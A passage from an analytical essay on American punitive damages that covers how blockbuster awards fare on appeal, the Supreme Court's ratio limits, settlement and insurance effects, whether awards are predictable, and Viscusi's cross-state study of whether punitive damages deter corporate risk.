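| *Proctor v. Upjohn* (a drug maker) | $124.6 million | $6.1 million | 5% |
| *Forti v. General Dynamics* | $100 million | $30 million | 30% |

These outcomes are not a random sample. Most settlement amounts are secret, and defendants may have paid a larger share in some of those settlements. Some of the reductions were also not final when Viscusi recorded them.

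An appeal can also lead to a larger award. Exxon won a new trial after an Alabama jury awarded $3.4 billion in punitive damages in a dispute with the state over money. The second jury lowered the compensatory damages from $87.7 million to $63.6 million but raised the punitive damages to $11.9 billion. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 billion in March 2004, and the Alabama Supreme Court threw them out in 2007.

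### How many large awards survive

Viscusi concluded that courts usually did not reverse blockbuster awards. Michael Rustad, a law professor who collected 355 punitive awards in product liability cases from 1965 to 1990, found that judges reversed or reduced about half of them. The two findings mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

By April 2004, defendants had appealed 39 of the 64 blockbuster awards. Appeals courts had reversed 14, and the appeals process had reduced another 11. Five appeals were still undecided. Of the 34 appeals with some result, 25, or about three-quarters, had led to a reversal or reduction, a higher share than in Rustad's sample. Courts had affirmed only two awards in full, and one of those was under appeal again.

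The cases also differ. Rustad looked only at product liability, and most of his awards were far smaller than $100 million. His period ended before the Supreme Court began striking down punitive awards as unconstitutionally large in 1996. Half of the blockbusters in the updated inventory involved financial loss rather than injury. Because the blockbuster cases were recent, Viscusi often had to record the outcome before the litigation was over.

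Settlements make it harder to say what the companies paid. Twenty-two of the 64 cases settled, one only in part, and 15 of the settlement amounts were confidential. The known settlements ranged from $7.5 million to the $3 billion that Texaco paid Pennzoil.

Viscusi emphasizes that the reduced awards were often still large. Of those that had started above $1 billion, all but the *Bullock* award were still worth at least $100 million. He suggests that the conduct in those cases may have been worse, or that the jury's huge figure may have influenced the judges who reviewed it. But he wrote too early to establish how much of these awards would survive. The Illinois cigarette award, the Exxon Valdez award and the Alabama award against Exxon all shrank or disappeared afterwards.

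A company that assumes blockbuster verdicts are paid in full will greatly overestimate what it is likely to pay, but $100 million is still a serious cost.

### Did the Supreme Court's ratio limit reduce awards?

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case about a $145 million punitive award against an insurer, changed the Exxon Valdez calculation. The Court treated a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages as a guideline rather than a rigid cap, but added that the limit might be 1 to 1 when compensatory damages are substantial.

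Viscusi calculated how this would affect the awards already on his list, excluding *Engle*. Only 43% of the blockbusters had a ratio of 9 to 1 or less, compared with over 90% of ordinary punitive awards in state courts. Capping every award at 9 to 1 would leave about 30% of the blockbuster money, and capping them at 1 to 1 would leave about 13%.

Del Rossi and Viscusi then tested whether juries and judges made fewer blockbuster awards after the ruling. They estimated that the annual number was 52% lower than it would otherwise have been. The median ratio among these cases also fell, from about 12 to about 2.

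The 52% figure depends on a forecast, since the actual number of awards barely changed. Viscusi's first list has 34 awards for the five years up to 2003, and the update has 31 for the next five. The estimate compares the second number with a trend of about 15% growth a year, which would have doubled the count in five years. The ruling prevented roughly half of the expected awards if that growth would otherwise have continued. The effect was smaller if growth was about to level off anyway, or if part of it reflected the search missing older cases. The fall in the ratios is more convincing because it does not depend on this forecast.

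Using a different method, Viscusi and McMichael similarly found that the ruling thinned the tail of the distribution, with the biggest reductions in the upper half of the blockbuster awards. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (Viscusi and McMichael, 2016) suggests that state caps also make blockbuster awards rarer.

Ordinary awards did not follow the same pattern. *Constitutional Limitations on Punitive Damages* (McMichael, 2013) compared awards from the same large counties in 2001 and 2005.

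| | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive awards | 212 | 163 |
| Average award (2005 dollars) | $5.2 million | $2.3 million |
| Median award (2005 dollars) | $67,000 | $114,000 |
| Median punitive ratio | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Awards above a single-digit ratio | 9 of 207 | 6 of 158 |

(The last row leaves out cases without compensatory damages.)

The share of awards above the limit fell only slightly, from 4.3% to 3.8%. After adjusting for the type of case, the parties and the county, McMichael found that the median award rose significantly. He suggests that juries and judges may have treated the limit as a target, or as permission to award more as long as they stayed below it.

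Theodore Eisenberg and Michael Heise examined the same survey in 2011, including its earlier rounds. They expected judges to respond to the Supreme Court more than juries would, because judges know the law and dislike being overruled. By McMichael's account, they found mixed evidence of any decrease, and juries' awards had changed more than judges'. They concluded that the ruling probably did not explain the change and that judges and juries were hearing different kinds of cases. Eisenberg and Martin Wells had also found that an earlier Supreme Court decision on excessive awards had no effect on ratios in published opinions.

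These results are compatible. The limit applies directly to most blockbuster awards but to only about one ordinary award in twenty-three, so even perfect compliance would barely change the typical award. McMichael's evidence that the ruling increased ordinary awards is weaker, because he has only one year of data before it and one after, and anything else that changed between 2001 and 2005 could have raised the median. Surveys of verdicts may also miss much of the ruling's effect, because judges often apply the limit after the verdict.

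The limit keeps courts from making up for the rarity of punitive damages by making them larger. In the earlier plant example, deterrence required a punitive award of about $1.7 billion, or 17 times the harm. A single-digit limit would cap that award at $900 million, and the 1 to 1 ratio that the Court suggests for large losses would cap it at $100 million.

### The settlement shadow

Most cases never reach a verdict, so verdict counts may understate what punitive damages cost companies. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $10 million in compensation, and one in ten such victories would also bring $20 million in punitive damages. The case is worth $5 million on average without the punitive claim and $6 million with it. If both sides value it that way, they will settle for about $1 million more, and no survey will record a punitive award.

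Polinsky raised this objection in 1997 against Eisenberg's early work, which had described punitive damages as rare and predictable. If the roughly 96% of tort cases that never go to trial all settled for amounts that reflected the same odds of punitive damages as tried cases, companies would pay 24 times as much for punitive damages in settlements as in verdicts. This is an upper limit, because courts dismiss many cases and plaintiffs abandon others.

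A company that fears a ruinous verdict may settle for more than the claim's average value. Viscusi argues that the prospect of a large award strengthens plaintiffs' bargaining position and leads some defendants to settle before trial. The Illinois nursing home that settled soon after a judge allowed a punitive claim fits this account, but one case cannot show how much the threat added to the settlement.

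There are also reasons to think punitive damages have a modest effect on settlements. Plaintiffs request them in only about a tenth of the trials they win, so in most cases the threat may never arise. Lawyers also know that judges cut large awards. Within two months of the $931 million award in *Beckman Coulter*, the plaintiff accepted $23 million, about 2.5% of the total verdict. If experienced lawyers value a blockbuster award they have already won at so little, the possibility of one should add less to a settlement than its size suggests.

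The most direct test is a 2005 study of tort cases filed in Georgia, in which Thomas Eaton, David Mustard and Susette Talarico found little sign that seeking punitive damages changed whether a case settled. This counts against the idea that punitive claims transform litigation in general, but they could still affect the size of settlements, which court files rarely record.

Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial. That is $17 million more than Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The extra could have been the price of avoiding a punitive award, but the plaintiffs may instead have expected more compensation, or expected the jury to hold Tesla responsible for a larger share. An outsider cannot tell how much of the $60 million was due to the threat of punitive damages, even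 knowing the offer, the verdict and the split between the two kinds of damages. For most settlements, none of these figures is public.

The threat of punitive damages probably affects settlements most when the evidence against the company is worst, such as documents showing that managers knew of a hazard. In those cases a punitive award is most likely and a public trial would be most damaging, so the company has the strongest reasons to settle. If so, surveys of verdicts miss many of the cases that matter most for deterrence.

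### Who pays when the company is insured

Insurance can weaken the incentive further. Suppose the company in the plant example faces $200 million in total damages, half of them punitive, and has a policy that covers everything above the first $10 million. If the premium stays the same whatever the company does, the $2 million precaution saves it only $150,000 a year in expected payments (a 3-point lower chance of an accident × a 50% chance of liability × $10 million). If the insurer inspects the plant and lowers the premium by the $2.85 million a year it expects to save, the full incentive returns.

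State laws against insuring punitive damages are meant to make the wrongdoer pay, but a settlement can get around them. The parties can describe the whole payment as compensation, which an insurer may cover, even if part of it was paid to avoid a punitive award. This gives the company a reason to settle before the verdict, while the insurer will still pay. Some large companies have also bought policies in Bermuda designed to cover punitive damages where American law would not allow such coverage.

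## Whether a company can foresee a punitive award

The threat of punitive damages can influence a safety decision only if the company expects to pay less after the safer choice than after the riskier one. The owner of the hypothetical plant won't buy the $2 million precaution unless it saves an extra $500,000 a year in expected liability. The table compares three ways courts might impose a $100 million punitive award on the owner.

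| When courts impose the award | Expected cost per year without the precaution | Expected cost per year with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a 1% chance every year, whatever the company does | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| In 30% of the accident cases the company loses, however careful it was | $750,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| In 30% of lost cases if it skipped the precaution, 2% if it installed it | $750,000 | $20,000 | $730,000 |

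If a company faces the same punitive award whatever it does, it has no reason to choose the safer option, even if the award is $10 billion. The threat might lead it to close the plant, but not to make it safer. If awards follow only accidents, preventing accidents saves the company some money, though in this example not quite enough to justify the precaution. The company will buy the precaution only if juries also treat careful and careless companies differently, and if it knows this when it decides.

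Predictability also matters for fairness to defendants. In *Bringing Predictability to the Chaos of Punitive Damages*, McMichael and Viscusi (2022) argue that the Supreme Court now gives predictability the same weight as punishment and deterrence, and they quote the Court's statement that awards "should be reasonably predictable". Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether awards are predictable.

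### The 1997 study

The case for predictability rests largely on *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues, 1997). The paper analyzed just under 3,000 jury trials from a single year in 45 of the most populous American counties. One statistical model estimated whether a winning plaintiff would receive punitive damages, and another estimated the size of the punitive award in cases that had one.

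The model of award size fitted the data better. Compensatory damages and a few features of the case, such as whether it involved toxic substances, explained 46 to 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the punitive award. (The base-ten logarithm of $1,000 is 3, and that of $1 million is 6. Researchers use logarithms because a few enormous awards would otherwise dominate the results.) The link between compensatory and punitive damages also appeared in 25 years of awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

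*Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 1998) reports that the model of whether juries award punitive damages at all explained only about 12% of the variation. That figure is a "pseudo-R-squared", a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes that tends to be lower than the ordinary percentage of variation explained, so the gap between 12% and 46% exaggerates the difference between the models. The broad type of case had the most influence. In the 2005 survey sample described earlier, about 20% of plaintiffs who won intentional tort cases received punitive damages, compared with less than 1% of those who won motor vehicle cases. A company can therefore foresee that an assault by its security guards is more likely to lead to a punitive award than a collision involving its delivery vans.

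### The formula in dollars

Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, defended punitive damages against Viscusi's proposal to abolish them. He summed up the 1997 result in a formula, which Viscusi quotes: the punitive award equals the compensatory award raised to the power 0.782, multiplied by 8.117. If *C* is compensatory damages and *P* is punitive damages,

*P* = 8.117 × *C*^0.782

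| Compensatory damages | Punitive damages from the formula | Punitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,900 | 1.09 |
| $100,000 | $66,000 | 0.66 |
| $1 million | $400,000 | 0.40 |
| $10 million | $2.4 million | 0.24 |

Because the power is less than one, a tenfold increase in the loss raises the punitive award only about sixfold, and the ratio falls.

Luban thought that punitive awards could hardly be more predictable than this. Viscusi replied that a formula, however many decimal places it has, does not show how far actual awards scatter around it. He was right, and the awards scatter very widely.

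The size of the scatter follows roughly from two survey figures given earlier: 60% of punitive awards from 1992 to 2001 were below $100,000, and about 11% were $1 million or more. If the logarithms of awards follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about one, which in dollars is a factor of ten. Explaining 46 to 47% of the variation shrinks the standard deviation by only about 27%, because statisticians measure variation in squared units. The remaining scatter gives these approximate ranges:

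| Compensatory damages | Formula | Middle half of awards | 95% of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $66,000 | $21,000 to $210,000 | $2,200 to $2 million |
| $10 million | $2.4 million | $750,000 to $7.8 million | $80,000 to $70 million |

These ranges are illustrations. They assume the same scatter for small and large losses. The bell curve also understates the most extreme awards, implying an average punitive award of about $0.9 million when the actual average was around $2.6 million.

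The formula also gives the typical award, but expected liability depends on the average. With this much scatter, the average is about four and a half times the typical award. If a company facing a $10 million loss has to pay punitive damages, it should therefore expect to pay around $11 million on average, rather than the typical $2.4 million. This estimate fits Vidmar and Holman's audit, which found an average ratio of 1 to 1 for losses this large.

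### Polinsky's and Viscusi's objections

In a comment titled *Are Punitive Damages Really Insignificant, Predictable, and Rational?*, Polinsky (1997) argued that the study's results were consistent with random awards. Viscusi quotes the more exact claim that juries' decisions to award punitive damages could be random within each jurisdiction and type of case. Suppose that juries in fraud cases decided whether to award punitive damages by rolling a die, and juries in car accident cases decided by drawing a card and looking for the ace of spades. A model that included the type of case could predict awards with some success, but no defendant could lower its chance of a punitive award by behaving better than others in the same type of case.

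Polinsky added that awards might not be rational even if they rose systematically with compensatory damages. Under the rule he developed with Shavell, the right ratio of punitive to compensatory damages depends on the defendant's chance of escaping liability, which the compensatory award does not measure. The formula's ratio falls as compensatory damages rise, which might be roughly appropriate if companies find large accidents harder to hide, but the 1997 study did not test that.

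Viscusi made several further objections. About a third of the trials were routine car accident cases, and only about 17% concerned product liability, medical malpractice or toxic substances. The share of winning plaintiffs who received punitive damages ranged from 0% to 27% by county, but some of that range must be chance, because the average county contributed only about 65 trials, including those that plaintiffs lost. Exxon, which was still fighting the Valdez award, partly funded Viscusi's research, though anyone can check most of his points against the study.

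Viscusi also objected to the use of logarithms. He pointed out that a $1 million award is a thousand times worse for a defendant than a $1,000 award, but its logarithm is only twice as large. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the ratio of the logarithms depends on the unit of money. In thousands of dollars, the logarithms would be 3 and 0. The gap between them is 3 in either unit, which counts as a large difference in the model. But Viscusi's conclusion holds, because defendants pay in dollars. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a model that explains 46 to 47% of the variation in logarithms explains only about 5% of the variation in dollars.

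The most useful variables in the model of award size were also ones a company doesn't know when it decides how safe to make a product, namely whether there would be compensatory damages and how large they would be. The 46 to 47% therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of what companies can foresee. This is a weaker reason to think they can foresee nothing, because compensatory damages are just as unknown in advance, and Viscusi himself relies on them to keep companies careful. A company can estimate the average cost of a type of accident from past accidents and claims. It could estimate average punitive damages in a similar way if it had enough cases, but it has very few for product liability.

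Viscusi's most important objection was that the model does not distinguish one safety decision from another. A manufacturer can learn from it the rate of punitive awards in product liability cases, but not whether leaving out a guard rail would raise that rate. He concluded that there would be no deterrent effect.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model contains no measure of how badly the defendant behaved, so it cannot show whether juries punish worse conduct more often. Some of the unexplained variation is disagreement between juries, but some probably reflects differences in conduct that a manager would know about and a researcher working from court statistics would not. The model could fit poorly even if juries punished every company that had concealed test results and no others. The unexplained share is therefore an upper limit on how random awards are, given the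 features in the model. The 1997 study does not establish whether companies can foresee punitive awards, so Viscusi cannot use it to show that they can't.

### Evidence on conduct

Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues (2010) later studied which plaintiffs ask for punitive damages. Awards look less random once researchers know who sought them. A request probably indicates some evidence of serious misconduct, because weak requests can backfire. But it may also reflect the lawyer's habits or the state's rules, and a manager cannot observe it in advance.

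Experiments with mock jurors can hold the defendant's conduct fixed, unlike court data. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book that reports about twenty such experiments. Participants shared moral intuitions about how reprehensible a defendant's conduct was, but the sums they awarded were erratic, and group deliberation made them larger and more variable. A company could therefore have a fair idea of which conduct would anger a jury but little idea of how much it would award.

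*Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two real trials in Alabama in which juries heard identical cases against the carmaker BMW, in the same court and before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. No model of the case or the company's conduct could have predicted both results. However, one pair of trials cannot show how often this happens, and the book presumably uses this pair because the contrast is so stark.

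### The ratio in the Exxon Valdez case

The dispute over predictability reached the Supreme Court in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*. Fisher (2009), in *The Exxon Valdez Case and Regularizing Punishment*, argues that the size of punitive awards troubled the Court less than their apparent unpredictability. The Court accepted that studies had not found a mass of runaway awards. But it justified its 1 to 1 limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages by citing the ratio's high average and high standard deviation, which it took from an article by Eisenberg and his colleagues.

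The researchers objected to this use of their work. In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) argue that the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages looked high and variable because the size of the compensatory award was ignored. Suppose nine plaintiffs each lose $1 million and receive $400,000 in punitive damages, while a tenth loses $2,000 and receives $100,000. The ratio is 0.4 in the first nine cases and 50 in the last. The average is 5.4 and the standard deviation is about 15, so the awards look erratic even though nine of the ten are identical.

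Real awards show some of this pattern, since the highest ratios in the Civil Justice Survey mostly came from cases with small losses. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells found that the ratio was reasonably stable when compensatory damages were high and much more variable when they were low, according to the fuller abstract in Horvitz & Levy's *Law Profs Contend Their Statistical Studies Were Misused* (2009). If that is right, the ranges estimated above are too wide for large losses and too narrow for small ones.

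This is a convincing reply to the Court's statistics, which Viscusi's side of the debate also rejected. In *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, Hersch and Viscusi conclude that the 1 to 1 limit lacks a sound scientific basis, partly because the Court used the median ratio in a sample of verdicts as an upper bound. About half of awards exceed the median, including many that nobody would call excessive.

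The reanalysis shows that someone who already knows the compensatory award can judge the likely punitive award better than the Court supposed. But it does not help a company predict whether there will be a punitive award, or which of its decisions would make one more likely.

### The largest awards

Blockbuster awards are the hardest to foresee and the most important to a large company. Hersch and Viscusi (2004) examined 63 of them in *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* and found that the juries' awards were highly unpredictable and not significantly correlated with compensatory damages.

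The missing correlation is partly a result of how the cases were chosen. A case with a $100 million loss reaches the $100 million punitive threshold at a ratio of 1 to 1, but a case with a $1 million loss needs a ratio of at least 100 to 1. The list therefore includes only the most extreme awards for small losses, which hides much of the relationship that exists across all awards. Still, the formula from the 1997 study is little use at this scale. It gives a punitive award of about $52 million for the $507.5 million in compensatory damages in the Exxon Valdez case, roughly a hundredth of what the jury awarded.

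McMichael and Viscusi extended the list to 167 awards. They conclude that the Court's decisions from 2003 to 2008 may have made blockbuster awards slightly easier to foresee, but that the improvement did not last. They describe the amounts as roughly as predictable as deaths from catastrophic floods. The comparison is a good one, but the threat of such an award could still deter. Towns build levees without knowing how many people the next great flood will kill, because they know that a levee reduces the danger. A company would likewise spend money to avoid a blockbuster award of unknown size if it knew which precautions made one less likely.

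### What a court can predict and what a manager can

A judge reviewing a punitive award, or a lawyer negotiating after a verdict, knows what the plaintiff lost and what the evidence showed. For them, predictability means that similar cases end in similar awards. The 1997 study and the 2010 reanalysis mostly concern this kind of predictability, which helps courts identify outliers and helps the two sides settle.

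Deterrence depends on what a designer or manager can predict before anyone is hurt. That person does not know who the victim will be, how large the loss will be or where the trial will take place. The Tesla jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and even longer after the company decided how Autopilot should work. The company may not know whether a judge or a jury will decide the case, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. Hersch and Viscusi found that juries were more likely than judges to award punitive damages and awarded more. Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues, in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, found no substantial evidence that judges and juries differed in how often they awarded them.

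A manager knows things that court statistics don't contain, such as what the safety tests showed, what a fix would cost and whether someone has decided to keep quiet about a defect. These facts matter because a punitive award often depends on what the company knew. An executive who reads a report of a dangerous defect and shelves it has good reason to think that the company's exposure to punitive damages has increased, even if the executive can't predict the amount. An executive who weighs the risk in good faith and decides that a precaution costs too much has a less clear warning, because jurors may punish that decision too. Tying punitive awards to what the company knew also gives managers some reason not to commission such reports.

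Punitive damages can deter a company even if its managers cannot forecast the exact award. If the plant's owner faced an equal chance of a $10 million or a $190 million award, instead of a certain $100 million, the average award would be the same, and the precaution would have the same expected saving. A cautious owner might even spend more on precautions because of the uncertainty. Erratic awards weaken deterrence mainly when the variation makes the average hard to estimate, or when awards depend so little on conduct that being careful does not lower that average.

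This distinction also helps in judging proposals to make awards more predictable. McMichael and Viscusi would limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. For cases in which someone is killed or injured, they propose a separate rule based on the value economists place on reducing the risk of death. Under a 3 to 1 limit, the plant's owner would know that an accident causing $100 million of property damage could cost it at most $300 million in punitive damages, but not which precautions would keep a jury from awarding them. McMichael and Viscusi acknowledge that the economic theory of deterrence requires unlimited awards, but they argue that the Court has put predictability first.

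Zubrzycki (2020) defends variability, arguing that fitting awards to particular cases serves purposes as important as those of uniformity. McMichael and Viscusi reply that variability undermines deterrence, but whether it does depends on its source. Variation rewards the safer choice when awards differ because some companies hid a danger and others tried to fix it. Managers can do nothing, however, about variation that arises because two juries reached opposite conclusions about the same conduct, as in the BMW cases.

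## Safety in states with and without punitive damages

If the threat of punitive damages makes companies more careful, states that allow such awards should be safer than similar states that do not. Viscusi's 1998 article on the social costs of punitive damages is the most direct test of this prediction. He classed Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, with about 18 million people between them, as having no punitive damages and compared them with the other 46 states and the District of Columbia. The four states looked no more dangerous than the rest. Viscusi concluded that punitive damages have no measurable deterrent effect and proposed abolishing them for corporate safety and environmental cases.

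Viscusi took his figures from public sources. A 1994 compilation listed about 33,900 toxic chemical accidents over five years, roughly 2,100 of which injured or killed someone. He also used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories handling listed toxic substances must report their releases. Counts of accidental deaths came from the National Safety Council, and figures on premiums came from an insurance industry handbook.

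| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Other states and DC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Those causing injury or death, per 100,000 people | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Facilities that reduced toxic discharges, 1992 | 36% | 36% |
| Facilities' reporting forms that showed a reduction, 1992 | 27% | 25% |
| Fall in total toxic releases, 1988–1992 | 32% | 35% |
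| Fall in total toxic releases, 1990–1992 | 24% | 14% |
| Deaths from surgical and medical mishaps per 100,000 people, 1994 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people, 1994 | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Product liability premiums per person, 1995 | $7.63 | $8.26 |
| Medical malpractice premiums per person, 1995 | $18.80 | $23.00 |
| All insurance premiums per person, 1995 | $988 | $1,002 |

(Some of these rates come from dividing Viscusi's totals.)

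Most of the differences favor the states without punitive damages, but chance could explain most of them. Viscusi divided each difference by its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. The result, called a t-statistic, usually counts as statistically significant if it is about 2 or more. In the table, only the difference in how much releases fell from 1990 to 1992 was significant. The four states without punitive damages also cut toxic discharges into surface water by 66% from 1988 to 1992, significantly more than the other states did.

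### Problems with the measures

Several of these measures would be poor guides to deterrence even with perfect data. The release figures mostly measure change over the period, but the states' rules on punitive damages were largely settled before it began. Any deterrence should therefore appear as lower releases throughout, not as a faster fall. A factory that had already cut its releases because it feared a lawsuit would have less left to cut.

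Factories also report their own releases, and plaintiffs can use the reports in court. Viscusi describes a California case in which people living near a landfill used inventory data to sue the tire maker Firestone over their fear of cancer. Companies in states with punitive damages may therefore write their reports more carefully, whether or not they run their plants more carefully.

Premiums depend on both the number of accidents and the average payment for each. If punitive damages reduced accidents by 10% but raised the average payment by 11%, premiums would hardly change, and comparing them would not reveal the drop in accidents. Viscusi acknowledges that these two effects work in opposite directions but still treats the similar premiums as evidence against deterrence.

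### Insurance and other differences between states

Viscusi divided the states with punitive damages by whether companies could insure against them. If insurers don't adjust premiums to a company's conduct, punitive damages should deter risk-taking most where the law forbids such insurance.

| Group of states | Chemical accidents per 100,000 people | Accidental deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
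| No punitive damages | 10.1 | 31.0 |
| Punitive damages, insurance forbidden | 10.8 | 32.3 |
| Punitive damages, insurance allowed | 16.7 | 42.0 |
| Punitive damages, insurance rules unsettled | 19.4 | 31.5 |

He compared each group only with the four states that had no punitive damages, and found no sign of deterrence. In the second and third rows, the states that forbid insurance look much safer than the states that allow it. A supporter of punitive damages could cite this as evidence of deterrence, but the two groups differ in other ways. The states that forbid insurance average about 8 million people and those that allow it about 3 million, and accidental deaths tend to be more common in rural states. Chemical accidents that caused injury or death were about equally frequent in both groups.

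Those two rows differ by almost ten deaths per 100,000, more than twice the gap in Viscusi's main comparison, even though both groups of states have punitive damages. Accident rates clearly vary a great deal between states for reasons unrelated to this part of the law.

In an appendix, Viscusi tries to allow for those reasons with regression analysis, which estimates how a measure varies with one factor while holding others constant. He ran 28 regressions, half of them with controls such as household income, manufacturing employment and the Republican share of the 1992 presidential vote. Each compares the three insurance groups with the states that have no punitive damages, for 84 comparisons in all. Four are significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce if punitive damages had no effect. None of the four suggests deterrence, since two show more accidental deaths in states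 that allow insurance and two show higher product liability premiums in the other two groups.

The estimates for the control variables are not very reliable. In the regression for serious chemical accidents, an extra thousand workers in the chemical industry is associated with 0.7 fewer accidents, an extra thousand in oil and gas extraction with 1.3 fewer, and an extra thousand in refining with 13 more. A larger chemical industry is unlikely to mean fewer chemical accidents. These industries cluster in the same few states, and a regression with ten explanatory variables and 51 observations probably cannot separate their effects. It may be just as poor at isolating the effect of punitive damages.

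One set of estimates does suggest deterrence. With the controls included, the share of facilities that reduced their toxic discharges was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher in the three groups with punitive damages than in the group without them. None of these differences is statistically significant, but 4.7 points is about an eighth of the 36% average, which would be a worthwhile effect if it is real.

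### Which states have no punitive damages

Theodore Eisenberg and David Luban published comments on the article in the same journal issue. According to Viscusi's reply, one objection in Eisenberg's comment, *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*, was that the four-state classification might be wrong. Louisiana, for example, did not allow punitive damages in product liability or medical malpractice cases, but Viscusi had placed it with the states that have them.

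The line between states with and without punitive damages is blurred. Viscusi says that Louisiana and Massachusetts allow punitive damages only where a statute authorizes them. He puts New Hampshire in the other group, but he notes that it had begun to permit them in narrow circumstances set by statute, which makes it look much like those two states. Michigan's nearest equivalent is a remedy for mental suffering, and Connecticut generally limits punitive damages to the cost of the litigation.

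Michigan matters most because it has more than half of the four states' population. Its remedy compensates victims rather than punishing the defendant, so Viscusi was right to include it. Connecticut is harder to classify, because awards called punitive damages there can add little to what a company would pay anyway.

Viscusi seems to have counted New Hampshire both as a state with punitive damages and as a state without them. The populations of his three insurance groups add up to 1.148 million more than his total for all states with punitive damages, and 1.148 million is New Hampshire's population. His regressions apparently treat it as a state with punitive damages, so they compare the rest of the country with three states rather than four. Without controls, a regression of this kind reproduces the average for the comparison group, and Viscusi's gives total insurance premiums of $984 per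 person. That is the average for Michigan, Nebraska and Washington. Including New Hampshire raises it to $988, the figure in his main results. New Hampshire is too small for the inconsistency to change the results much.

In response to Eisenberg, Viscusi moved Louisiana into the group without punitive damages and repeated the comparisons of deaths and premiums. He again found no significant difference overall and called his results "quite robust". But reclassifying this one state shrank the gap in accidental death rates from 4.1 per 100,000 people to 1.8. Louisiana's rate was 42.2, so moving it raised the rate in the states without punitive damages from 31.0 to 33.2 and lowered the rate in the remaining states from 35.1 to 34.9. Viscusi did not report a similar test for Massachusetts.

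### How large an effect the study could miss

Eisenberg also questioned whether fifty states were enough to settle the matter. Viscusi replied that each state's figure summarizes the experience of many companies, often over several years, and so contains much more information than a single observation. This reduces the random error within each state, but he conceded that it does not reduce the error from having only fifty states to compare.

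For accidental deaths, nearly all of the uncertainty is of the second kind. The four states had about 5,500 accidental deaths in 1994. If such counts varied only by chance, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.4 deaths per 100,000. In Viscusi's results, the difference was 4.07 deaths per 100,000 and its t-statistic was 1.09, so the actual standard error was about 3.7 (4.07 ÷ 1.09).

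A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. In this study, that is 7.3 deaths per 100,000, or nearly a quarter of the four states' death rate. The study therefore had little statistical power to detect a smaller difference.

| True difference in accidental deaths per 100,000 | As a share of the four states' rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
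| 1.5 | 5% | 7% |
| 3.1 | 10% | 13% |
| 7.3 | 24% | 50% |
| 10.5 | 34% | 80% |

A 7% chance is hardly better than the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect at all.

Punitive damages could not plausibly have changed total accidental deaths by a quarter. The total includes falls at home, drownings and crashes between private drivers, most of which no company's safety policy could have prevented. Luban told Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large corporations, that courts award punitive damages for egregious conduct, not for every unsafe act. Suppose one accidental death in ten resulted from corporate conduct bad enough to attract punitive damages, and the threat of them prevented half of those deaths. Total accidental deaths would fall by about 5%, saving roughly 4,500 lives a year in the states with punitive damages. Viscusi's comparison would almost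 certainly have missed an effect that small.

The other measures have similar limits. A difference in medical deaths had to reach about 43% of the four states' rate to be statistically significant. In the regressions for chemical accidents, the difference had to be 300 or more accidents per state, when the average state had 665. The threshold was about seven percentage points, or a fifth of the average, for the share of facilities reducing discharges, and about 15% of the average for total insurance premiums.

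Surface water discharges were the least precise measure. In the regressions, the standard errors were all above 100 percentage points from 1988 to 1992, even though discharges can fall by at most 100%. Increases have no upper limit, so a state with tiny discharges one year and moderate ones a few years later can show an increase of several hundred percent, and a few such states can dominate the results. The four states' significant advantage on this measure disappeared in the regressions, and the measure is weak evidence for either side.

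Viscusi also dismissed Eisenberg's suggestion to use statistical methods designed for counts, arguing that they matter only when counts are low and that his were large. Most were, but New Hampshire's rate for medical deaths works out to 14 deaths and Nebraska's to 20, so a few deaths more or less would noticeably change either state's rate.

### Companies that operate nationwide

Luban's main objection was that a company in Michigan considers the law of every state where someone might sue it. He told Multinational Monitor that there are "relatively few businesses that are strongly local". A manufacturer that sells the same ladder everywhere expects about 93% of its accidents to happen in states with punitive damages, because the four states without them have only 7% of the population. If the threat of punitive damages leads it to strengthen the ladder, buyers in Michigan get the stronger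 ladder too. Punitive damages could then prevent thousands of injuries without producing any difference in safety between states.

Viscusi replied that he had chosen local risks, such as chemical spills and medical mishaps, for this reason. He also argued that even if a company sets one safety level for the whole country, the states without punitive damages only weaken the deterrent effect, because the company responds to its average exposure across the states where it operates. He is right about the company's incentives, but this does not answer Luban's objection. Viscusi's study measures differences between states, and a company with a single nationwide policy creates no such differences, however strongly punitive damages influence that policy.

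The more companies set nationwide policies, the more this weakens the study. If punitive damages prevented 10% of accidents, and companies with nationwide policies were responsible for 60% of accidents, accident rates in the two groups of states would differ by only about 4%.

The objection is weaker for some measures than for others. It has little force for medical deaths, because doctors and hospitals work locally. Chemical companies may run plants in many states, but they can take more precautions at some plants than at others. Viscusi points out that job deaths respond to state differences in workers' compensation, and water pollution to state differences in enforcement, which suggests that companies' safety policies are not always the same across states. But those costs fall on a particular workplace more predictably than a rare punitive award does.

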